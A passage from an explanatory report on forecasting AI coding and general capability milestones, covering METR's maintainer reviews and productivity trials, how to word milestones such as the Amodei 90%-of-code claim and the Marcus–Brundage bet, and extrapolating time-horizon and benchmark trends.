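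The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. They rated the average one 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of their objections must have been about details. METR counted 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose fixes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. But some maintainers may have recognised the human fixes, in which case 68% is too high a standard and the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

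Even when fixes passed the tests, maintainers rejected some for poor style, for breaking other code, or for failing to solve the problem at all. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4's fixes were accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then did better on quality. A forecaster who counted only acceptances would have seen almost no progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but the reasons for rejection made the next improvement easier to foresee.

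Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a pull request after the maintainers comment, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. It expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults. However, it told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The gap therefore reflects what an agent delivers when someone gives it an issue and no further help.

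It is much less clear whether the gap between test scores and acceptance is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects acceptance rose faster than test scores. The evidence for discounting the level of a test score is much stronger than the evidence for discounting its rate of improvement. The size of the discount for models newer than Sonnet 4.5 is unknown.

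One of METR's checks seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. The maintainers also looked at 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a good fix. If so many tests are unfair, the maintainers should have found more such issues. But the sample is small and comes from three of the 12 projects, and a fix that fails an unfair test may well be bad for some other reason.

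### Whether programmers get faster

A fix that needs half an hour of repairs could still save time. METR had already tested this between February and June 2025, in the randomised trial that supplied the 18 issues. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on their own projects, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed 246 tasks of about two hours each, and for nearly every task a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

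The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate than the programmers'. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. Leading models of the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified, which may have encouraged the optimism.

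Because the programmers wrote down their tasks before the coin toss, nobody could look more productive by splitting one job into three. The result applies to a narrow setting. The programmers were experts in codebases that averaged over a million lines and had strict standards, and only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. The result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI tools, but it is still a good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

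METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect, ranging from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning programmers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones.

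By then, METR no longer trusted the design. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Among those who did take part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore tended to miss the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, and METR thinks its estimates of the time saved are probably too low. The recorded times also became unreliable, because people worked on something else while an agent was busy.

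METR has considered shorter experiments, better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and having each person do all their tasks either with or without AI. The last option stops people from choosing which tasks to submit, but makes it even harder to recruit anyone who relies on AI. Other methods avoid this recruitment problem but bring back self-selection. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven of its technical staff had time savings of between 1.5-fold and 13-fold on the tasks they did with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. METR treats this as a loose upper limit on the real benefit, because people give an agent the tasks it does well, including some they would never have done by hand.

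For that reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more *value* they produced with AI, not how much faster they were. With AI, a researcher may quickly build an interactive data display that would have taken a long time by hand but isn't worth nearly that much time. The workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*. These are again people's estimates of their own productivity, and the 2025 trial showed such estimates to be wrong by about 39 percentage points.

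Company records avoid the problems with both refusals and opinions. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technical chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They compared each programmer's monthly output before and after the programmer started using AI, and accounted for other changes at the company by using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed as a comparison group.

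The company came close to the target in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Output rose by about 12% when a programmer first used AI and kept growing with use. A strict adjustment for changes that affected everyone in the same month puts the estimated gain at 1.5-fold at the observed level of use, and it reaches twofold only after about nine months. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were larger, so the programmers were not simply cutting their work into smaller pieces. But they chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company also paid for unlimited use, and He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

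The gains were mostly in newer codebases, with very little in the old ones. That fits the 2025 slowdown, which METR measured on large, long-established projects. It doesn't prove that codebase age explains the different results, since the company's programmers also had better models and more practice than those in METR's study.

Meanwhile the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and the people increasingly approved without comment. The company did not revert or repair merged changes more often than before, which is decent evidence against a sharp fall in quality, although code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause problems. The change in reviewing also makes merged pull requests a less reliable milestone. A busy reviewer who approves without comment applies a lower standard than METR's maintainers, who read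 each pull request closely, so an agent's acceptance rate can rise without any improvement in its code.

### From more code to finished software

Even good code is useful to customers only once a company releases it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had greatly increased coding activity but increased releases much less. Data from CircleCI, a company that runs automated checks on other companies' code, suggest one possible reason. According to O'Reilly, CircleCI found that the volume of checks rose by 59%, while the median team's throughput fell by 7% on its main branch, the shared version of the code from which teams normally release. Only 70.8% of attempts to build the software succeeded, the lowest rate in five years.

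The figures don't quite support O'Reilly's conclusion that more code exists than ever but less of it reaches users. The 59% seems to describe all teams together, while the 7% describes the median team, so a minority of very active teams could account for most of the 59%. Total releases may still have grown, as Demirer, Musolff and Yang found. In both sources, writing code was not the only thing holding releases back. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix whatever breaks, and a higher test score for a model doesn't necessarily speed up any of that.

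### Projects far beyond the measured range

In early 2026, agents did much better on some projects than their scores would have led people to expect. The longest measured time horizon was then about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities again* mentions agents that wrote a web browser, wrote a compiler for the programming language C, and converted a very large game to run on another system. Cotra estimated that each project would have taken people many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than most people had expected.

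Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) that agents can do far longer tasks when they can check their own results easily and cheaply. For example, an agent building a compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can run, can test it by compiling thousands of small programs, running them and comparing the output with the right answers. Each failure reveals something to fix. The agent may make foolish mistakes, but it usually finds them, and it can keep working for as long as someone pays for the computing.

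Easy checking also helps in training, because a company can automatically reward a model for every correct result. But Greenblatt thinks it matters more whether an agent can check its own work as it goes. He expects a wide gap in performance between tasks an agent can check itself and tasks that only the company can check during training, and a smaller one between those company-checked tasks and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

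SWE-bench is graded automatically, but the agent can't see the tests that decide the result, so it can't work through them one failure at a time. It can write its own tests, but those won't catch a requirement that nobody mentioned. A benchmark can therefore be easy for its owners to grade while the agent taking it has only a rough idea of whether it has succeeded.

Greenblatt estimated that on easily checked tasks that need few new ideas, the task length an agent could manage half the time was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, and possibly over 100 times longer. He had expected a factor of four. For ordinary tasks inside AI companies, he thinks agents manage lengths only a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. If both estimates are right, the same model could manage tasks about 40 times longer in one part of a company than in another.

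Greenblatt tried two very large projects himself, each of which he thought would take people three to 30 years of work. After an hour or two of written guidance and some reminders, his agents produced what looked to him like three to 12 months of useful work on them. One result was close to a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The code for both was poor. The agents tended to stop before the work was finished, and they sometimes worked on the wrong things. Greenblatt judged the results himself and hasn't named the projects, so these numbers are much weaker evidence than METR's blind reviews. The compiler and the browser at least show that agents have also succeeded on this scale outside his setup.

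Cotra offers another explanation, that very long projects are often collections of shorter ones. A hundred-question arithmetic test takes a child an hour, but no question takes more than a minute. If a month of programming divides the same way, an agent that can do each part may be able to do the whole month's work. She doubts this works completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

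A compiler is both easy to check and fairly easy to divide, so it doesn't show which of the two matters more. In another trial, Greenblatt asked his agents to improve a piece of AI research that was already well optimised, where improvements were easy to measure. They made only between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, because they were bad at thinking of ideas and choosing which to pursue. Easy checking was evidently not enough there. It seems to help most when many small, fairly obvious corrections will eventually produce the right result.

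### Reading a score for a particular project

A forecaster could apply this evidence to two possible milestones. In the first, an agent rewrites an old file-compression program in a modern language, and the new version produces the same output as the original on a million files. In the second, an agent adds gift vouchers to a shop's ten-year-old website, and the shop's programmers accept the change without asking for corrections. Suppose a person would need four months for the compression program and two days for the vouchers.

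The agent can check what the new program should do by running the old one, and it can compare their output as often as it likes, so it can find anything it breaks the same day. The code doesn't have to be elegant, either. These conditions make the job easier than its length suggests, though by length alone the vouchers should come first by a wide margin. A benchmark of short fixes with hidden tests probably understates an agent's chances here, especially if the testers allowed one attempt and a small computing budget.

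The score is more likely to overstate the agent's ability on the voucher job. The shop's programmers will have unwritten habits, and a change can break several of them and still pass every test. Somebody has to decide what happens when a customer returns a book bought partly with a voucher, and the agent may not notice that a decision is needed. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the tests, after allowing for their own inconsistency, and most of those fixes were for jobs of under an hour with a written description. If the score comes from public code that the model may have seen in training, it should be discounted further, since the shop's code is private.

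The required reliability can reverse the order again. Greenblatt's long estimates are for tasks that an agent completes half the time. For a 90% success rate, he thought agents could manage tasks of more like hours or days, even when the work is easy to check. One working compression program out of several attempts would satisfy the milestone as worded above, but a company converting 50 old programs, each for a waiting customer, needs an agent it can count on every time.

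## Wording a milestone so that it can be forecast and judged

Details of wording other than the required success rate can also change a milestone's probability. People often leave these details out, and discover that they meant different things only when they try to decide whether a model has reached the milestone.

### What makes a milestone useful

A useful milestone matters in itself, and no trick can satisfy it. It comes early enough for people to act on it, and it is clear enough for two judges to agree on whether it has been met.

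People often forecast a substitute for what they care about because the substitute is easier to score. They once asked when computers would play good chess, hoping to learn when computers would think, but chess needed much less thinking than they had supposed. Similarly, GPT-4 could pass the bar exam without being able to do a lawyer's job. The exam is a reasonable check on people because someone who can answer the questions usually has the memory and care that legal work requires, but a model may be able to answer them without having those qualities.

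Any milestone of the form "an AI does this for the first time" is vulnerable to tricks that satisfy only its wording. In 1984 a publisher brought out *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a collection of odd stories and poems by a program called Racter. It could have counted as the first published book by a computer, although a human author would probably have struggled to sell the same book. Similarly, an agent could satisfy "a project accepts a contribution from an AI without human help" by correcting one spelling mistake.

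A few words can sometimes close a gap in a milestone's wording. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. Moll and Ho win unless American output per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which measure growth from the previous peak. Without that condition, a 20% collapse followed by a full recovery would count as 25% growth.

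The two sides are unlikely to dispute the result, since they can check it against an official statistic. But the bet would make a poor warning, because an economy growing that fast has already changed a great deal. The "high-level machine intelligence" that respondents to the 2025 forecasting survey gave dates for would also make a poor warning. Epoch AI gives the definition as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines that did half of all tasks would already matter enormously, so a forecast meant to give people time to prepare needs an earlier milestone.

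Judges would have more trouble with "transformative AI", which usually means AI that brings about a change as large as the industrial revolution. Suppose this year's systems would have caused such a change within ten years, but next year's systems cause it within one. A judge could reasonably say that transformative AI arrived in either year. Forecasters also need to know what to assume, for example whether to allow for a catastrophe or a deliberate slowdown in AI development before the forecast date.

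### A specification with nine entries

Most disagreements of this kind disappear if the wording covers nine things. The table applies them to a milestone in which an agent organises a day of talks for a local history society.

| Entry | Wording | A change that would move the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Organise a day with six speakers and 60 guests, from choosing the date to paying the last bill | Stopping at "writes a plan" makes it far easier, because no speaker has to say yes |
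| Inputs | A one-page brief, the membership list and a budget of £3,000 | Last year's e-mails would give the agent a hall and a caterer that worked before |
| Human comparator | A volunteer who has run two such days | A professional organiser would set a higher standard |
| Success rate | Nine days out of ten, each for a different society | One out of ten would allow a lucky success |
| Cost limit | £200 of computing for each day | £20,000 would pay for many agents to check each other, but no society would spend it |
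| Scaffold and human help | Any scaffold on general sale; a person may sign contracts but not correct the agent | If the secretary approves every message, the secretary may be doing the difficult part |
| Judge | Each society's committee, by majority vote | The company selling the agent has a reason to be generous |
| Evidence | All messages and receipts from all ten attempts | A company's video could show one success chosen from many attempts |
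| Date | All ten days take place by 31 December 2027, and the evidence is public by 31 March 2028 | With only the first date, nobody knows how to treat a success reported in January |

The success rate that a milestone requires often affects the forecast more than the rest of its wording. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time and its attempts are independent. In ten attempts, it is practically certain to succeed at least once, but it has only a 38% chance of succeeding at least eight times and a 15% chance of succeeding at least nine times. If the milestone doesn't state the required rate, two forecasters who agree about the agent could therefore give forecasts of 99% and 15%.

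Less obviously, the evidence entry lowers the forecast, because the trials may never be run. Ten trials need ten willing societies and someone to pay for the computing. If a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that agents will be good enough by the date, and a 30% chance that anyone will run the trials if they are, the forecast should be 21%. A forecast of the ability alone needs a rule for the case where nobody runs the trials, such as letting a judge decide from similar work.

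### The claim that AI would write 90% of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a forecast that left most of these entries blank. He was speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, in answer to a question about jobs (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure. He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

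If he meant all the code that programmers write anywhere, he was almost certainly wrong. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded this after six months, though it noted that an exact share would be extremely hard to measure. Surveys in 2026 still found much less than 90%. According to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, developers at more than 500 organisations attributed 27.4% of their code to AI in the first quarter, and nearly twice that by June. ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* (2026) reports an average of about 47% from a survey of more than 15,000 professionals that JetBrains, which makes programming tools, ran between May and July.

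These surveys don't measure the same thing. DX counts code that AI generated without major human rewriting, while JetBrains counts only code that an agent wrote entirely. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes another survey, in which respondents put AI's share at 42% for 2025 but could include code that AI had only "significantly assisted". The JetBrains figure is also an average over people. About 22% of its respondents had agents write more than 80% of their code, and if those people produce far more lines than their colleagues, AI's share of all lines could be well above 47%.

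Public code gives an even wider range. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a trained program to detect AI-written functions in 80 million contributions to Python projects. It put the AI-written share at about 29–30% for American contributors at the end of 2024, according to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026). *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) counts only contributions that declare AI involvement, in 5,682 projects that much other software depends on. That share was 0.48% in August 2025, within Amodei's window, and 5.32% in July 2026. The two studies cover different projects, which may explain some of the roughly sixty-fold gap between 0.48% and 29%. But the lower figure is a minimum, because many people who use AI don't declare it.

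The most charitable reading limits the forecast to Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined that reading about seven months after the forecast. By then Amodei had told the businessman Marc Benioff that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when pressed, he said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research drew on his public statements and private conversations with employees to estimate that AI wrote about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged. The share was probably closer to 90% if all useful code was counted, including single-use scripts. So the forecast was false for merged code and may have been true for the broader count, which is hard to measure.

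Later figures from inside the company also varied. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, put the share across Anthropic at "pretty much 100%", while a spokesperson said 70–90%, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a figure with a clear definition, reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into production in May 2026. In a footnote, Anthropic says its leaders' estimates of 90% or more also covered scripts and experimental code. It calls the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. Anthropic had not reported that Claude wrote 90% of merged lines 14 months after a forecast that this would take three to six months.

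The following wording would have settled the matter:

> In September 2025, language models will write at least 90% of the lines that Anthropic merges into its production code. Engineers may give any instructions and spend any amount on computing, but a line that a person rewrites counts as human-written. The count covers work that employees do or might otherwise have done, and leaves out training data, copied libraries and files generated by other automatic tools. An outside auditor will count the lines from the company's records, and publish the result and the method by 31 December 2025.

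The restriction to work that employees might have done comes from Redwood Research's ruling on the claim. Without it, Anthropic could reach 90% by having a model generate practice problems for other models. If Redwood Research's estimate of 50% is even roughly right, the answer would have been no, because 50% is too far below 90% for gaps in the records to change the result.

A clear answer would still have revealed little about programmers' jobs. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) points out that AI now writes software that nobody would otherwise have written. If a company's engineers still write 1,000 lines a week and agents add 9,000, AI's share is 90% even though it hasn't replaced any of the engineers' lines. Redwood Research guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive.

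Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that the share of lines of code written by AI is "a very weak criterion". He listed several stronger ones, in this order: AI writes all the code; AI does 90% of a software engineer's present tasks, including testing and writing memos; AI does all of those tasks; and demand for engineers falls by 90%. A forecast of one of these would have been more useful to someone worried about jobs.

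### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. They list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Four are things they would expect of ordinary adults: following a new film, following a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learning the basics of almost any new video game. Two require expertise: writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The other four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a program can check.

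If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel that both men accept will decide, with broad discretion and as many months as it needs. It will judge whether each task is feasible with modest resources, suggested as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, so a task can count even if nobody has had a commercial reason to attempt it. The AI can be tailored somewhat to each task, but using ten completely separate systems would not count.

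If AI fails at the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, it can do at most seven of the tasks, which is below the threshold, so Marcus wins. Brundage therefore needs AI to succeed at one or more of these three prize-level tasks, which have the vaguest wording. For instance, the judges would have to decide whether OpenAI's claimed proof of the cycle double cover conjecture could count as a "Nobel-calibre" scientific discovery, even though mathematics has no Nobel Prize.

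Two of the easier-sounding tasks needed rewording after publication. An obituary now has to match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality. The mathematics task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs, which could have meant any proof ever written. It now requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. The proofs can use only results that are already in libraries of computer-checkable mathematics or that take limited extra reading to reach. "Bug-free" has not been reworded, although few human-written programs of 10,000 lines would meet that standard.

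Both men have promised to donate their full stakes whatever happens, so the bet only decides who chooses the charities. The 10 to 1 odds are therefore weaker evidence of their beliefs than they would be in an ordinary bet, where Brundage should want at least a 91% chance of winning.

The bet is still open, and because the judges can take months, a verdict may not come until well into 2028. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, gave Marcus an 83% chance. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would convert proofs. These forecasts are compatible with the first, partly because their deadline is later and partly because Brundage could win both tasks and still lose the bet. All of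 these forecasts are now too old to be a guide to the result. Since then, Astra's near-perfect run on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles has made the video-game task look much closer, though those are small games and the bet covers almost any game.

### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

In January 2020 a Metaculus user, Anthony (2020), asked *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* A single system has to do four things:

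- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by conversation
- answer Winograd questions, pronoun puzzles like those in WinoGrande
- score as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university-entrance exam, from images of the pages
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

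It must also be unified enough to do things like explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress in the game.

These criteria are much more specific than "weakly general AI". A company could train one model on exactly these four tasks, and the question would resolve without any great advance in generality. The question could also stay open after someone built a far more general model, because nobody had organised the Turing test or tried the game under those limits. Some versions of the wording also require the training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which would be hard to verify for a model trained on much of the web.

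*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest part because it is the only one in which people try to make the system fail. It also depends most on who the judges are. An inattentive judge may mistake a fairly weak chatbot for a person, while an expert may know a question that exposes a strong one. Metaculus's administrators have had to explain, using transcripts of earlier contests, how they interpret this requirement.

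The median forecast on Metaculus has moved later. At the end of August 2025 it was 19 April 2027, with the middle half of predictions running from January 2026 to June 2030. Two months later it was 17 October 2027. By 26 July 2026 it was 23 August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters, according to Metaculus's list of questions about artificial general intelligence. The expected wait grew from about 20 months to 25 during a year in which models improved greatly. Perhaps forecasters now doubt that anyone will run and document all four tests soon, but we can't confirm that from the median alone. The median partly reflects whether forecasters expect someone to hold a chatbot contest, so it isn't purely a forecast of when general intelligence will arrive.

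### Depending on a company's categories

A question writer can borrow someone else's criteria instead of inventing new ones, but their owner may later change them. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating in four areas, using the levels in the company's 2023 safety framework. For persuasion, the median respondent gave a 40% chance that the rating would rise from medium to high. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so the organisers had to void the question and could not use a Brier score to measure how accurate the forecasts were.

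The other three questions resolved yes. The median forecasts had been 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Even these forecasts were partly about OpenAI's conduct, since the company had to decide that a model had crossed a risk threshold and then announce it. Epoch AI thinks the 30% forecast was too low mainly because respondents underestimated how much models could help people without expertise, though they may also have overestimated OpenAI's incentive to understate the risk.

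The persuasion question needed a fallback, such as three named experts who would apply the 2023 definition of "high" to OpenAI's best model if the company dropped or rewrote the category. A better question would have left OpenAI out and asked, for example, whether a model would change more minds than trained campaigners in a randomised trial. Voided questions can also distort a forecaster's record. If companies tend to drop a category when their models approach its upper levels, the missing answers would mostly have been yes.

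### Precise wording favours tasks that suit AI

A list of precise milestones is likely to over-represent the work that AI does best. The tasks that are easiest to specify are often also the easiest to check, and Greenblatt's programming projects suggest that agents do unusually well on such tasks.

Amodei makes a similar distinction in the interview with Patel. He is very confident that AI will be able to do programming jobs from start to finish within one or two years, but a little less sure about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He also says that skill at checkable tasks already carries over substantially to others. Patel replies that people don't need such checks to become good at something, so the emphasis on them suggests that models generalise less well than people do. If Amodei is right, AI should meet precisely worded milestones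 only slightly before it can do other work, but if Patel's doubt is justified, it could meet all of them years before it can do most jobs.

Sampling tasks at random, instead of picking ones that look easy to judge, would remove much of the bias. A forecaster could ask what share of a random sample of reported software bugs an agent will fix to the maintainers' satisfaction. The sample should come from newly reported bugs, because agents will already have fixed many of the easier old ones. Suppose agents can fix half of all bugs, and programmers use them as soon as they can. The old bugs still open will mostly be those that agents can't fix, so an agent tested on them could score close to zero without having got any worse.

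The other option is to keep some milestones that are hard to specify and measure how unreliable the judging is. Before anyone makes a forecast, two judges could rule separately on a set of trial cases. If they disagree on 10% of the cases and are equally likely to be wrong, each is wrong about 5% of the time. If one of those judges will decide the outcome, a forecaster who is certain that an agent will succeed should then forecast 95%.

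## Extending a measured trend to a date for a real-world task

Once a milestone is clearly worded, the forecaster has to estimate its probability. If a measured ability has grown steadily for several years, one way is to assume that it will keep growing and calculate when it will reach the level the milestone requires. Most arguments about such forecasts are about the rate of growth, but the date can depend just as much on how the forecaster relates results on test tasks to a real job.

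### How METR measures a time horizon

The measurement people extend most often is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. Its unit is the working time of a skilled person, which means something outside the test, unlike a percentage score.

METR first times people on a set of tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If one programmer takes an hour and another takes four, the length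 is two hours instead of two and a half.

The agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The curve is easiest to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^k

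Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1, which is a 50% chance. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the odds are 4.

METR found that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply that k is about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. On this curve, Opus 4.5 has a 60% chance of completing a task of about 2 hours 24 minutes and a 40% chance of completing one of more than nine and a half hours. Because success falls so gradually with length, a small change in the required success rate changes the horizon a lot.

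A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular task may be much higher or lower. In METR's analysis of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

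Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate does not show whether a system performs reliably, and he considers unreliability the main weakness of these systems. METR also publishes 80% horizons and finds that their long-run trend is very similar to that of the 50% horizons, but the two can diverge over shorter periods. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Three months later, Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than double GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer.

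The same curve does not give a reliable 99% horizon. For Opus 4.5 the formula gives about seven seconds, far outside the range where METR has useful data. METR says measuring it properly would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could badly distort the result. Marcus is right that the published figures don't settle this question, so forecasting a milestone that requires near-perfect reliability takes other evidence.

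### Trends that combine benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't depend on one set of tasks. Epoch AI calculates it from the scores of many models on many benchmarks, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method gives each model a capability C, and gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. If the slope (α) is 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%. The original study found the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks together. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on both benchmarks, and the scale can continue after any one benchmark saturates.

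On the study's original scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The team also found a formula for converting capability into a METR time horizon:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, while METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold annually, doubling about every four months.

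The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, while a typical single benchmark explained 62%. SWE-bench Verified alone did worse than guessing the average. This is a good reason to prefer the index to any single score, though the index and METR's horizon both rely mostly on tasks that are easy to grade.

The public version of the index uses different units. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points on this version correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At the start of 2026 the index was rising by about 15.5 points a year, which again implies a doubling about every four months.

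Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) forecast a benchmark score from a date in two steps. It first fitted a straight line from models' release dates to their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from Elo to the benchmark score. The intermediate step helps because far more models have an Elo rating than a score on any particular agent benchmark. The team compared six methods on 38 older models before choosing this one.

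A February 2025 forecast was that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, or 54% with a basic scaffold. The best agents were expected to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Some of the forecasters thought these predictions were too cautious, because most of the models they had used predated the training of models to reason at length before answering.

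The best score in early 2026 was 80.9%, so the 87% forecast was about six points too high, which is fairly good for an eleven-month forecast. Part of the error may come from flawed problems in the benchmark, since release dates and Elo ratings contain no information about them.

### The choice of data window

The period used to measure a trend can affect the forecast more than anything else about the method. When Cotra made her January 2026 forecasts, the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she worked out what the different measured growth rates would have implied for a year later:

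| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon after a year, from 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2024 and 2025 | about 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | 54 hours |

These answers use the same starting point and the same assumption of steady doubling, yet they differ by a factor of more than three without anyone having to make a mistake.

In January, Cotra instead used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and raised that to a median of 24 because growth might have become faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was around 40, so two of the three extrapolations in the table were above her 80th percentile. She also left out a month of growth by counting from the start of January, although Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November.

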